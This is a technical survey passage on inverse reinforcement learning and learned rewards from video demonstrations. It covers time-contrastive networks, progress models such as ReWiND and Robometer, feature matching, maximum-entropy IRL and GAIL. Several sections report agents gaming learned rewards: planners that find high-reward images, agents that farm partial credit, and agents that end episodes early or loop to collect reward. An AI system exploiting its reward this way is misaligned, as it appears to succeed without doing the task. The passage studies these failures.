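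Salimans and Chen's restarts scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge, but the checkpoint reward needs neither the game's points nor a simulator that can restart mid-game. However, it requires a new embedding for each game, and the videos have to show the agent's own task in a world that works the same way.

### The whole path, its stages or its last frame

A time-contrastive network gets its training signal from two cameras that film the same scene. Let a be a frame from one camera, p the frame that the other camera took at the same moment, and n a frame from a different moment in the same sequence. Training aims for

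‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f is the embedding and m is a fixed margin. Images of the same moment move together even if they look different, and images of different moments move apart even if they look alike. The reward then uses clock matching and penalises both the squared distance, which dominates when the robot is far off, and a version of the plain distance, which still gives a clear signal close to the target.

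Sermanet and colleagues trained this embedding on about an hour of footage of people pouring, people handling cups in other ways, and robot arms. The reward came from one video of a person pouring. After 10 rounds of 10 attempts, the robot reliably poured most of the beads. It did not learn the task with an embedding trained on the same footage without pairing the cameras. Using the whole path gives the robot a target at every step, but it also imposes the strict timing that limits motion trackers. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) add in *XIRL* that a time index is also a poor guide when parts of the task can happen in any order.

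Stage classifiers use only a few moments of the demonstration. *AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) trained a robot arm to operate a coffee machine and to fetch a cup from a drawer, using 30 and 20 videos of a person respectively. An image-translation network first converted the person's frames into images of the robot doing the same thing. A user marked the frames at which each stage ended, and a classifier for each stage learned to distinguish those frames from all other robot images. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the current image completes the stage. In ten trials per task, the robot completed the coffee task eight times and the cup task seven times. Behaviour cloning from remotely controlled demonstrations succeeded nine times on the coffee task and four times on the cup task.

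This reward doesn't describe how to get from one stage to the next. In the cup task, the arm tended to bump into the drawer on its way to the cup until Smith and colleagues added a stage in which it moves up and out of the way. Their version that learned from the entire translated videos never completed either task, but it inferred actions and cloned them instead of using a reward, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

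The simplest method uses only the last frame of each demonstration. Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of these frames into a goal g and use the reward −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ, where κ is the average distance to the goal at the start of a demonstration. They train the embedding on the round trip from frame t of one video to the most similar part of another and back, penalising the squared difference between t and the frame number reached. The reward doesn't compare the agent with a reference trajectory, so the agent needn't match a demonstration's speed. They tested this on simulated agents of four shapes that sweep objects into a zone, where the gripper-shaped agent took more than twice as long as the longest stick-shaped one. A reward learned from three of the shapes taught the fourth faster than the other learned rewards they tested, including one from a single-camera time-contrastive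 network. Zakka and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, but the reward doesn't change once the agent starts to train, and Mu and Su list goal distances of this kind among the directly defined rewards.

In the corridor, keeping only the end of the demonstration fails badly if the distance counts cells. The demonstrated walk ends in cell 2, where it began, so Still is a perfect match at every step. Cutting the recording when the box opens makes cell 4 the goal. Walking straight there and waiting then gives a total distance of 3 over nine steps, against 15 for fetching the key first, so the agent ends up at a locked box without the key.

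A better measure of distance can fix this. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) train an embedding, VIP, on everyday first-person videos so that the distance between a frame and the goal frame approximates the discounted number of steps between them. The first move towards the key takes the agent further from the box, but it reduces the number of steps until the box is open from 6 to 5. The embedding can capture this only if the key is visible and the training videos contain comparable detours.

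VIP's reward is the reduction in distance from one frame to the next. Without discounting, these reductions add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the route has no effect on the total. On a real robot with about 20 demonstrations per task, Ma and colleagues used the reward to give more weight to the demonstrated steps that made the most progress. Compared with plain cloning, this raised the success rate over ten attempts from 20 to 90 per cent for folding a towel and from 10 to 60 per cent for placing a toy melon.

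### High reward without the task

A learned distance is reliable at best on images that resemble its training videos, and an agent that searches for reward will find images that don't. Ma and colleagues saw this in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, such as opening a cupboard. A planner tried out sequences of actions in the simulator and chose among them by distance to a goal image. When it could try more sequences per step, success with VIP rose to 44 per cent, but success with the other embeddings often fell, although one of them, R3M, had learned from the same collection of videos. A stronger search should find higher rewards, so a fall in success means that actions with higher reward were worse at the task. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking. With several embeddings, the planner on average moved the robot further from its goal pose. VIP's distances shrink more smoothly along a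 video, which leaves fewer false peaks in the reward for the planner to exploit, but it still failed more than half the time.

A reward based on demonstrations can give credit to failed attempts because demonstrations show only success. Zakka and colleagues note that their reward gives partial credit to an arm that moves towards a drawer and collides with it. This credit helps early in training, when the reward would otherwise be zero, but an agent can also collect it repeatedly without opening the drawer.

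In Smith and colleagues' system, the robot stopped whenever a classifier labeled a stage complete, and a person pressed a key for success or failure. After a failure, the image became a negative example, along with others from random movements around the same spot, and the classifier was retrained. This corrects the classifier's errors where the robot exploits them. The coffee task took 131 key presses and the cup task took 126.

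### Progress models trained on failures

More recent systems learn a single reward for many tasks and create examples of failure in advance. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on top of pretrained image and language models. The network takes an instruction and the video so far, and outputs progress between 0 and 1. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the target is t/T. For a video that doesn't match the instruction, the target is 0 throughout. To imitate failure, the training procedure plays a successful video forwards to a random point and then backwards, so that a robot that has grasped a cup appears to drop it. In a ten-frame video that runs to frame 6 and rewinds three frames, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

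The network could base its predictions on a frame's position in the video instead of its content, so Zhang and colleagues mark only the first frame's position. The target t/T still has a flaw, because it keeps rising when the demonstrator pauses.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, plus a large public collection of robot videos. They then tested it on 17 tasks that needed new movements. It improved on earlier reward models by 23 to 74 per cent on measures such as how well reward tracks progress. When robots learned new tasks with it, they did twice as well as the baselines in simulation, and a real two-armed robot improved fivefold on its pretrained policy. Such ratios can look large when the starting point is low. A person also signalled success during training, which earned the robot a bonus, so these experiments still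 used a sparse task reward. Zhang and colleagues could not replace the person with a threshold on predicted progress, because the range of the predictions varied from task to task.

Rewinding a successful video only produces failures that retrace it, so it can't show a robot missing the cup altogether or pushing it off the table. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds real failures. Progress at each moment of a failed attempt is hard to label, so the model learns from these videos by comparison. Given two videos and an instruction, it predicts which video does the task better. A successful demonstration should rank above a failed attempt, a video of the right task above one of a different task, and a forward video above its rewound copy. The model still learns frame-by-frame progress, but from demonstrations and artificial failures with known targets. It also estimates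 whether the task is complete, which ReWiND left to a person. All training videos have eight frames, so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

Robometer builds on a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters and is trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. On videos from six new scenes at three institutions and on outside benchmarks, its rewards were 14 per cent better than those of earlier models at ranking videos correctly and 32 per cent better at separating successful attempts from poor ones. Ranking existing videos is an easier test than training an agent, because the videos don't change in response to the reward. Liang and colleagues therefore also used the model to train policies by reinforcement learning and to select good demonstrations for imitation. They report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each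 use.

*RoboReward* (2026) scores an attempt only once, at the end. Its training examples include videos paired with altered instructions and videos cut short, according to *Dream2Reward* (2026), a later reward model. With a single final score, the agent can't collect partial credit along the way, but its reward is sparse again.

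## How does matching a distribution of behaviour yield a reward?

Penalising an agent for deviating from a demonstrated path usually doesn't suit highway driving, because the other cars are in different places on every drive. Abbeel and Ng (2004) raise this objection in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver's priorities, such as avoiding collisions or keeping to the right lane, carry over between drives much better than the exact path does. Abbeel and Ng therefore compare what the agent and the demonstrator do on average over a whole drive, and derive a reward from the difference.

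### Feature expectations

A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a state, such as 1 if the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k known features with unknown weights:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these features, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces:

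μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the expected return of π is w · μ(π). If μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations, the gap in return between agent and demonstrator is

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that ‖w‖ is at most 1. An agent whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's therefore earns a return within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the weights are.

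The argument resembles the one for occupancy measures, but matching feature averages needs much less data. A short recording can't show how often a driver visits each of millions of states, but it may give a fair estimate of 15 averages. However, the guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. If the true reward has another component, the possible loss grows with the size of that component.

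To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and repeats two steps. It first finds the reward weights, with ‖w‖ at most 1, that maximize the demonstrator's margin over the best policy found so far. It then trains an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls below ε, the algorithm stops and mixes the policies, choosing one at random at the start of each episode.

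Suppose the corridor has two features, the number of steps spent to the left of cell 2 and the number spent to the right of it. Without discounting, Demonstration scores (3, 3). The algorithm starts with Still, which scores (0, 0).

| Round | Widest margin | Weights (left, right) | An optimal policy for these weights | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | (0.71, 0.71) | Go to cell 1 and wait | (8, 0) |
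| 2 | 3 | (0, 1) | Go to cell 3 and wait | (0, 8) |
| 3 | 0 | None needed | None needed | – |

A mixture that waits in cell 1 in three episodes out of eight, waits in cell 3 in another three and stands still in the remaining two has an average score of (3, 3). This matches the demonstrator's average exactly, but the mixture never opens the box. The guarantee still holds because the mixture and the demonstrator have equal expected returns under any reward that gives a fixed amount per step on each side, but the task reward does not have that form.

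With better features, the method can work from very little data. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a driving simulator with 15 features, five for the car's lane or side of the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person then picked a policy by inspection.

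| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.01 |

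In the last two styles, the demonstrator spent the same share of time in collisions, on purpose in one and through indifference in the other, and the weights reflect that difference. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees performance, but they caution that it guarantees nothing about the weights. Nobody could measure performance directly here because there was no true reward.

Two minutes is far less data than the theory requires. With 15 features, the theoretical bound calls for about 19,000 demonstrations to bring the return within a tenth of its largest possible value with 95 per cent confidence. The bound covers the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a grid of 16,384 cells whose hidden reward depended on 64 regions, the method came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few trajectories. Three simple methods that copied actions needed far more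 trajectories or never came that close.

### A game between reward and policy

Abbeel and Ng's two steps can be seen as moves in a game. One player chooses a reward under which the demonstrator does better than the agent, and the other changes the policy to remove the advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use this game to describe a large family of imitation methods. Up to a change of sign, the reward player maximises

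(1/T) × (E_demonstrator[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_agent[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)])

over a class F of permitted reward functions f, where T is the number of steps, and the policy player minimises the same quantity. If the agent is able to copy the demonstrator's policy, it can bring the value of the game down to 0.

The largest value that the reward player can reach is an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between their averages of any one function in F. If F contains the functions w · φ with ‖w‖ at most 1, the best w points from μ(π) to μ_E, and the metric is Abbeel and Ng's distance ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖. If F contains every function whose values at any two states differ by no more than the distance between those states, the metric is the Wasserstein distance. A larger F can reveal more differences between the distributions, but with few demonstrations,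 some of those differences are accidents of the recording.

In a task with ordered steps, the true reward depends on the history, and Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that no class of functions of a single recorded state can capture this. For example, no such function can determine whether an agent fetched a key before it reached a box. Either the state has to include that history, or the functions have to take whole trajectories as input.

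The reward player's latest choice also corrects the current policy, so it may be useless for training another agent. In round 2 of the corridor example, the agent gets reward only for time on the right, because the collection already contains a policy that goes left. A new agent trained on this reward alone would walk to the right and stay there. Anyone who wants to reuse a reward therefore has to check that an agent trained on it from scratch learns the task.

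Swamy and colleagues use the game to explain why some imitation methods accumulate errors faster than others. A method can match either rewards at each step or action values, which are the expected totals of future reward after an action. In the table, ε is the average discrepancy per step that remains after training, and the last column omits constant factors.

| What the method matches | Interaction with the environment | Demonstrator answers queries | Worst gap in return |
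|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | εT |
| Action values in the demonstrator's states | No | No | εT² |
| Action values in the agent's states | Yes | Yes | εHT |

H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues' DAgger works under the conditions in the last row.

The difference between εT and εT² comes partly from what ε measures. Suppose that in a task of 100 steps, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of stepping off a cliff at the start, after which it loses one unit of reward at every step. On average, it loses about 1 unit. In the demonstrator's states, the only error is a 1 per cent chance of a wrong action in one state out of 100, an average of 0.0001 per step. On the agent's own trajectories, the time spent at the bottom of the cliff also counts, which raises the average discrepancy to 0.01. Both bounds then give the same loss,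 since 0.01 × 100 and 0.0001 × 100² are both 1. Matching rewards has the better bound because its ε already includes the consequences of the mistake. This also makes a small ε harder to achieve, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In the two-feature corridor, many other mixtures also score (3, 3), including Demonstration on its own. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that feature matching gives no reason to prefer one over another. They choose the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as even as possible. They measure evenness by entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where P(ζ) is the probability of path ζ.

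Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Solving it with one Lagrange multiplier per feature, collected in a vector θ, gives for an environment without randomness

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ))

where the sum in Z runs over all possible paths. The multipliers act as reward weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the total reward of a path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7. The demonstrator no longer has to be perfect, because the model expects worse paths now and then.

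The same θ makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. Their average log-probability is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f(ζ) under the model. The gradient for improving θ is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight rises. When the gradient is zero, the features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

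Suppose only three walks through the corridor are possible, Demonstration, Reversed and Still, and the only feature is the number of steps outside cell 2. The feature is 6 for Demonstration and Reversed and 0 for Still, so the demonstrated value is 6. The feature's weight starts at 0, and a step of a quarter of the gradient raises it to 0.5.

| Weight | Demonstration | Reversed | Still | Expected feature | Gradient |
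|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 5.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 5.99 | 0.01 |

The weight would keep rising forever, because the expected feature stays below 6 as long as Still has any probability. In practice, a penalty on large weights or stopping training early prevents this. More training can't raise the probability of Demonstration above a half, because Reversed has the same feature value and therefore always gets the same reward. A second feature that is 1 when the agent visits cell 0 before cell 4 would distinguish them. With a weight of 1 on this feature and 0.5 on the original one, Demonstration has a probability of 72 per cent and Reversed 27 per cent. The designer has to come up with this feature first, much as the designer of a distance reward has to come up with the right distance.

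Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how taxi drivers choose routes. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and described each road segment and turn with 22 features, such as road type, speed and number of lanes. The road network had over 300,000 states. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict routes for the remaining 7,403 from each trip's start and destination.

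| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice among actions, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the best alternative is statistically significant but small. Still, one advantage of learning a reward is clear from the setup. A copied route is useful only between the places it connects, but Ziebart and colleagues could use one set of weights for every trip because they assumed that the weights don't depend on the destination.

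### Replacing the inner loop with samples

Every gradient step needs the expected features under the current weights, and these depend on all possible paths. The corridor has 6,561 action sequences of eight moves. Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming to avoid listing them. For each state and number of steps left, a backward pass sums the exponentiated rewards of all continuations, and these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent visits each state. In the corridor, the backward pass adds only 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 terms.

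This requires a table of states and a model of how actions change them. A robot with 30 joints, each in one of ten positions, has 10³⁰ states, too many to list in a table. Without a table, the algorithm has to train a policy by reinforcement learning to find out what behaviour the current reward produces. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same problem, since it changes the reward after each complete reinforcement learning run and then has to start training again.

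Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples from a policy that learns alongside the reward. If the policy produces path ζ with probability q(ζ), then

Z(θ) = average of exp(θ · f(ζ)) / q(ζ) over paths sampled from the policy

Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others. The same correction applies to the expected features. The algorithm updates the reward with these estimates, improves the policy a little under the new reward, and samples again. It never has to solve the control problem completely between reward updates. The reward can also be a neural network instead of a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

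The estimate is reliable only if the policy regularly produces the paths that contribute most to Z. In the three-walk corridor with a weight of 0.5, the true value of Z is 20.1 + 20.1 + 1 = 41.2. Suppose the policy stands still 98 per cent of the time and produces the other two walks 1 per cent of the time each. A batch of 50 samples then has a 36 per cent chance of containing only Still, which would give estimates of 1.02 for Z, 0 for the expected feature, and 6 for the gradient instead of 0.15. If the policy instead produces paths in proportion to their exponentiated reward, every sample gives exactly 41.2. Improving the policy under the current reward therefore also improves the next estimate of the reward. Adversarial methods also alternate between updating the policy and the reward, but they learn the reward by training a discriminator.

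### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell recognised this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The conditions are linear inequalities requiring that, in each state, the demonstrated action leads to at least as much future reward as any other. A reward of zero satisfies all of them for any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

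Ng and Russell responded by choosing a reward that makes the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the objection that such margin methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues add that there may be no single reward that makes this true if the demonstrator makes mistakes.

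Maximum-entropy models rule out the zero reward for a different reason. With zero weights, all paths in the corridor example are equally likely, and the expected feature is 4 when the demonstrated value is 6. But many other rewards remain. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them. For an unchanging policy with discounting, it becomes

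r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and c can be any function of the state. The terms with c amount to potential-based shaping. They change the rewards along the way but leave the policy the same, so no amount of data from that policy in that environment can reveal c.

Setting c to zero gives the reward log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the demonstrator is more likely to take. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that all rewards in this family, including log π, give the same difference in value between any two policies if the environment and discount factor stay the same. Someone who only wants to compare policies in the demonstrator's environment therefore doesn't need the true reward.

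Two rewards can explain a demonstrator's behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose a demonstrator without the key usually walks left to fetch it, and then someone swaps the key and the box. The reward log π, where π is the demonstrator's policy, still favours walking left, which now leads to a locked box. A reward of 1 for opening the box would lead the agent to walk right and fetch the key.

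Additional data can resolve some of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the optimal policies for two different discount factors, or for two environments whose transitions differ enough, determine the reward up to a constant. In the corridor, this would mean watching the same demonstrator after the swap. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments can guarantee that a reward transfers to a new environment, even if they don't identify it completely, provided that the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

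The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features in different layouts. One layout allows trajectories that reveal more about the reward. A reward learned in that grid works in both, while a reward learned only in the other grid can fail when used in the first.

Several imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Each limit rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set that remains. They prove that this set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if no demonstrator is nearly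 optimal, as long as the group covers enough of the relevant behaviour. The method depends on the stated limits being right.

### Cheaper and more precise estimates

If additional data aren't available, an assumption can take their place. Economists who infer preferences from choices often fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, at zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this assumption in an algorithm, GenPQR, that avoids alternating between fitting a reward and fitting a policy. GenPQR first estimates the demonstrator's policy by classification, as behaviour cloning does. It then estimates action values from recorded transitions by standard regression and uses them to compute the one reward that fits the assumption.

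In the corridor, the second step has a short solution. Fix the reward for staying put at zero in every state. Staying leaves the state unchanged, so the formula for consistent rewards becomes

0 = log π(stay | s) + c(s) − γc(s), which gives c(s) = −log π(stay | s) / (1 − γ)

Once c is known, so is the reward of every other action. But the method is fragile. With γ = 0.9, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies errors by ten, so estimating the probability of staying at 5 per cent when it is really 10 per cent raises c by 6.9. If the demonstrator never stays put, as in Demonstration, the logarithm is infinite. GenPQR's theory therefore assumes that every action has a nonzero probability in every state.

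GenPQR depends less on a single rare action because it allows other assumptions, such as a known average reward in each state. In its experiments, it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a fixed reference action, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew. The recovered reward is still only as accurate as the assumption. For example, if the true reward for doing nothing varies from state to state, fixing it at zero produces a unique but incorrect reward.

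In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) improve the known bound on how many demonstrations the game version needs. For maximum-entropy rewards that are linear in features, they prove that the error in the distribution of trajectories falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning fell only with 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations cut the bound to a half, rather than to a quarter as in the new result. The squared error in the reward's weights, counting only differences that affect behaviour, also falls in proportion to 1/n. The proof doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state, and it allows for a demonstrator whose behaviour no reward in the class explains perfectly.

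Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show when the game has no advantage over cloning. If the permitted rewards are the logarithms, up to a constant factor, of all the policies that cloning could choose from, both methods have the same solution, even on a finite set of demonstrations. Each of these rewards makes its own policy optimal, with a value of zero in every state, so the environment does not affect the calculation. The knowledge that inverse reinforcement learning adds must therefore come from restricting the reward, for example to a short list of features that matter on a highway.

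## How do adversarial methods learn such a reward from samples?

Guided cost learning depends on an estimate of Z that fails when the policy rarely produces the paths that contribute most to Z. In the same year, Ho and Ermon recast the problem as classification. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator, usually a small neural network, learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for steps that resemble the demonstrator's. The discriminator is therefore the reward player in the game between reward and policy. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

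### One round of training

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its present policy, and the algorithm records the pairs of state and action.
2. The discriminator D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a pair comes from the demonstrator, takes one training step. The step raises the average of log D over the demonstrator's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the agent's pairs.
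3. The algorithm gives each of the agent's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy a little under this reward. It limits how far the policy can move, because the estimates are noisy.

Ho and Ermon's own formulas use the opposite convention, in which D is the probability that a pair comes from the agent.

Ho and Ermon arrived at this procedure by asking what policy results when an algorithm first infers a reward and then trains an agent on it. If the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This is undesirable when the recording is finite, because the policy would never do anything that the demonstrator happened not to do in it. A reward restricted to a few features, however, may fail to distinguish the demonstrator from a poor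 imitator. GAIL allows any positive reward but adds a penalty that depends on the demonstrations, chosen so that inferring the reward becomes the same problem as training a discriminator.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator on the humanoid task with every amount of data tested, whereas behaviour cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

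Part of this advantage comes from how researchers prepare the data. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that such tests keep only every twentieth step of a demonstration to make the task harder. With complete trajectories, cloning does about as well as GAIL. The paper also points out that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps, but the agent may have to take up to 25 million steps of its own.

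### What the discriminator's output means

For one pair of state and action, let p be the demonstrator's occupancy and q the agent's. The discriminator's objective at that pair is p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives

D = p / (p + q), and therefore D / (1 − D) = p / q

A perfectly trained discriminator gives the ratio of the demonstrator's occupancy to the agent's, even though the algorithm has only samples from each. If the demonstrator's density at a point is 0.3 and the agent's is 0.1, the discriminator's output D is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and D / (1 − D) gives the ratio, 3.

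GAIL's reward is one of several ways to convert D into a number. The table shows three of them for three pairs of densities.

| Reward | Demonstrator 0.3, agent 0.1 | Equal densities | Demonstrator 0.1, agent 0.3 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 | Always positive |
| log D | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.39 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | Either |

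All three increase with D, so they rank steps in the same order, but training with each one minimises a different divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). Let ρ be the agent's occupancy measure, ρ_E the demonstrator's and m the average of the two.

The reward log D − log(1 − D) equals log(p/q). Its average over the agent's steps is −KL(ρ‖ρ_E), so the agent minimises KL(ρ‖ρ_E). This divergence heavily penalises behaviour that the demonstrator never shows, but only lightly penalises leaving out behaviour that the demonstrator does show. If the demonstrator turns left half the time and the agent always turns left, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69, whereas KL(ρ_E‖ρ) would be infinite.

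With −log(1 − D), the relevant quantity is the discriminator's own objective. At the best possible D, it equals

KL(ρ‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m) − log 4

The two divergences add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when ρ and ρ_E are equal. A policy step that raises −log(1 − D) reduces this divergence. A similar calculation for log D gives KL(m‖ρ_E). These results assume an ideal discriminator and small policy steps. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that all episodes have the same length.

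Once the agent matches the demonstrator, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, so every step gets the same reward. The final discriminator is therefore useless for training a new agent.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

If an episode can end early, the sign of the reward matters as much as its shape, as it does for distance rewards. Most algorithms implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends, so positive rewards favour long episodes and negative rewards favour ending early.

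Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the effect of positive rewards with a task in which the demonstrator goes directly from A to B and then to the goal. The agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal.

| Move | Share of demonstrator's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B to A | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

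With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the move back to A no reward, but that move lets the agent collect the reward for going from A to B twice.

The reward log D is always negative, so an agent can do better by ending the episode early. Suppose a robot imitates a walk perfectly, so that D is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69 per step. Over a long episode, its discounted total is about −69. A robot that falls over after ten clumsy steps with D = 0.05 gets −3.0 per step, but its total is higher, at about −29. The form log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that it is mostly negative at the start of training, when the agent is easy to tell from the demonstrator. The agent therefore often learns to end episodes early before it learns to imitate.

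Their remedy, part of a method called discriminator-actor-critic, treats the time after an episode ends as a state of its own. Every action in this absorbing state leads back to it, and an extra number in the state marks it. The algorithm adds the absorbing state to both the demonstrator's and the agent's data, so the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. If the algorithm adds one such step to each episode in the example, the direct route earns 97.7 and the detour 96.4, because an agent that finishes sooner starts collecting the absorbing state's reward sooner. The robot also can no longer escape its penalties by falling. The walking demonstrator never reaches the absorbing state, so D is low there. If D is 0.05 again, the robot still receives a penalty of 3.0 per step after it falls.

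This bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 and uses no demonstrations. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot must keep hopping without falling, the agent still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behaviour cloning. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same form of positive reward failed completely, even when learned from 600 human demonstrations. The agent learned this task quickly when the absorbing state had its own reward.

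Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect in a much larger study, which compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes last longer when the agent behaves better. On these five, −log(1 − D) clearly did best without an absorbing state, but adding one removed its advantage. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the reward's sign.

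Discriminator-actor-critic also reduces practice by a factor of about ten. It keeps the agent's old experience and trains both the policy and the discriminator on it. The discriminator therefore compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the agent's past policies rather than only its current one. This can be corrected, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method works well without the correction.

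### When the two distributions barely overlap

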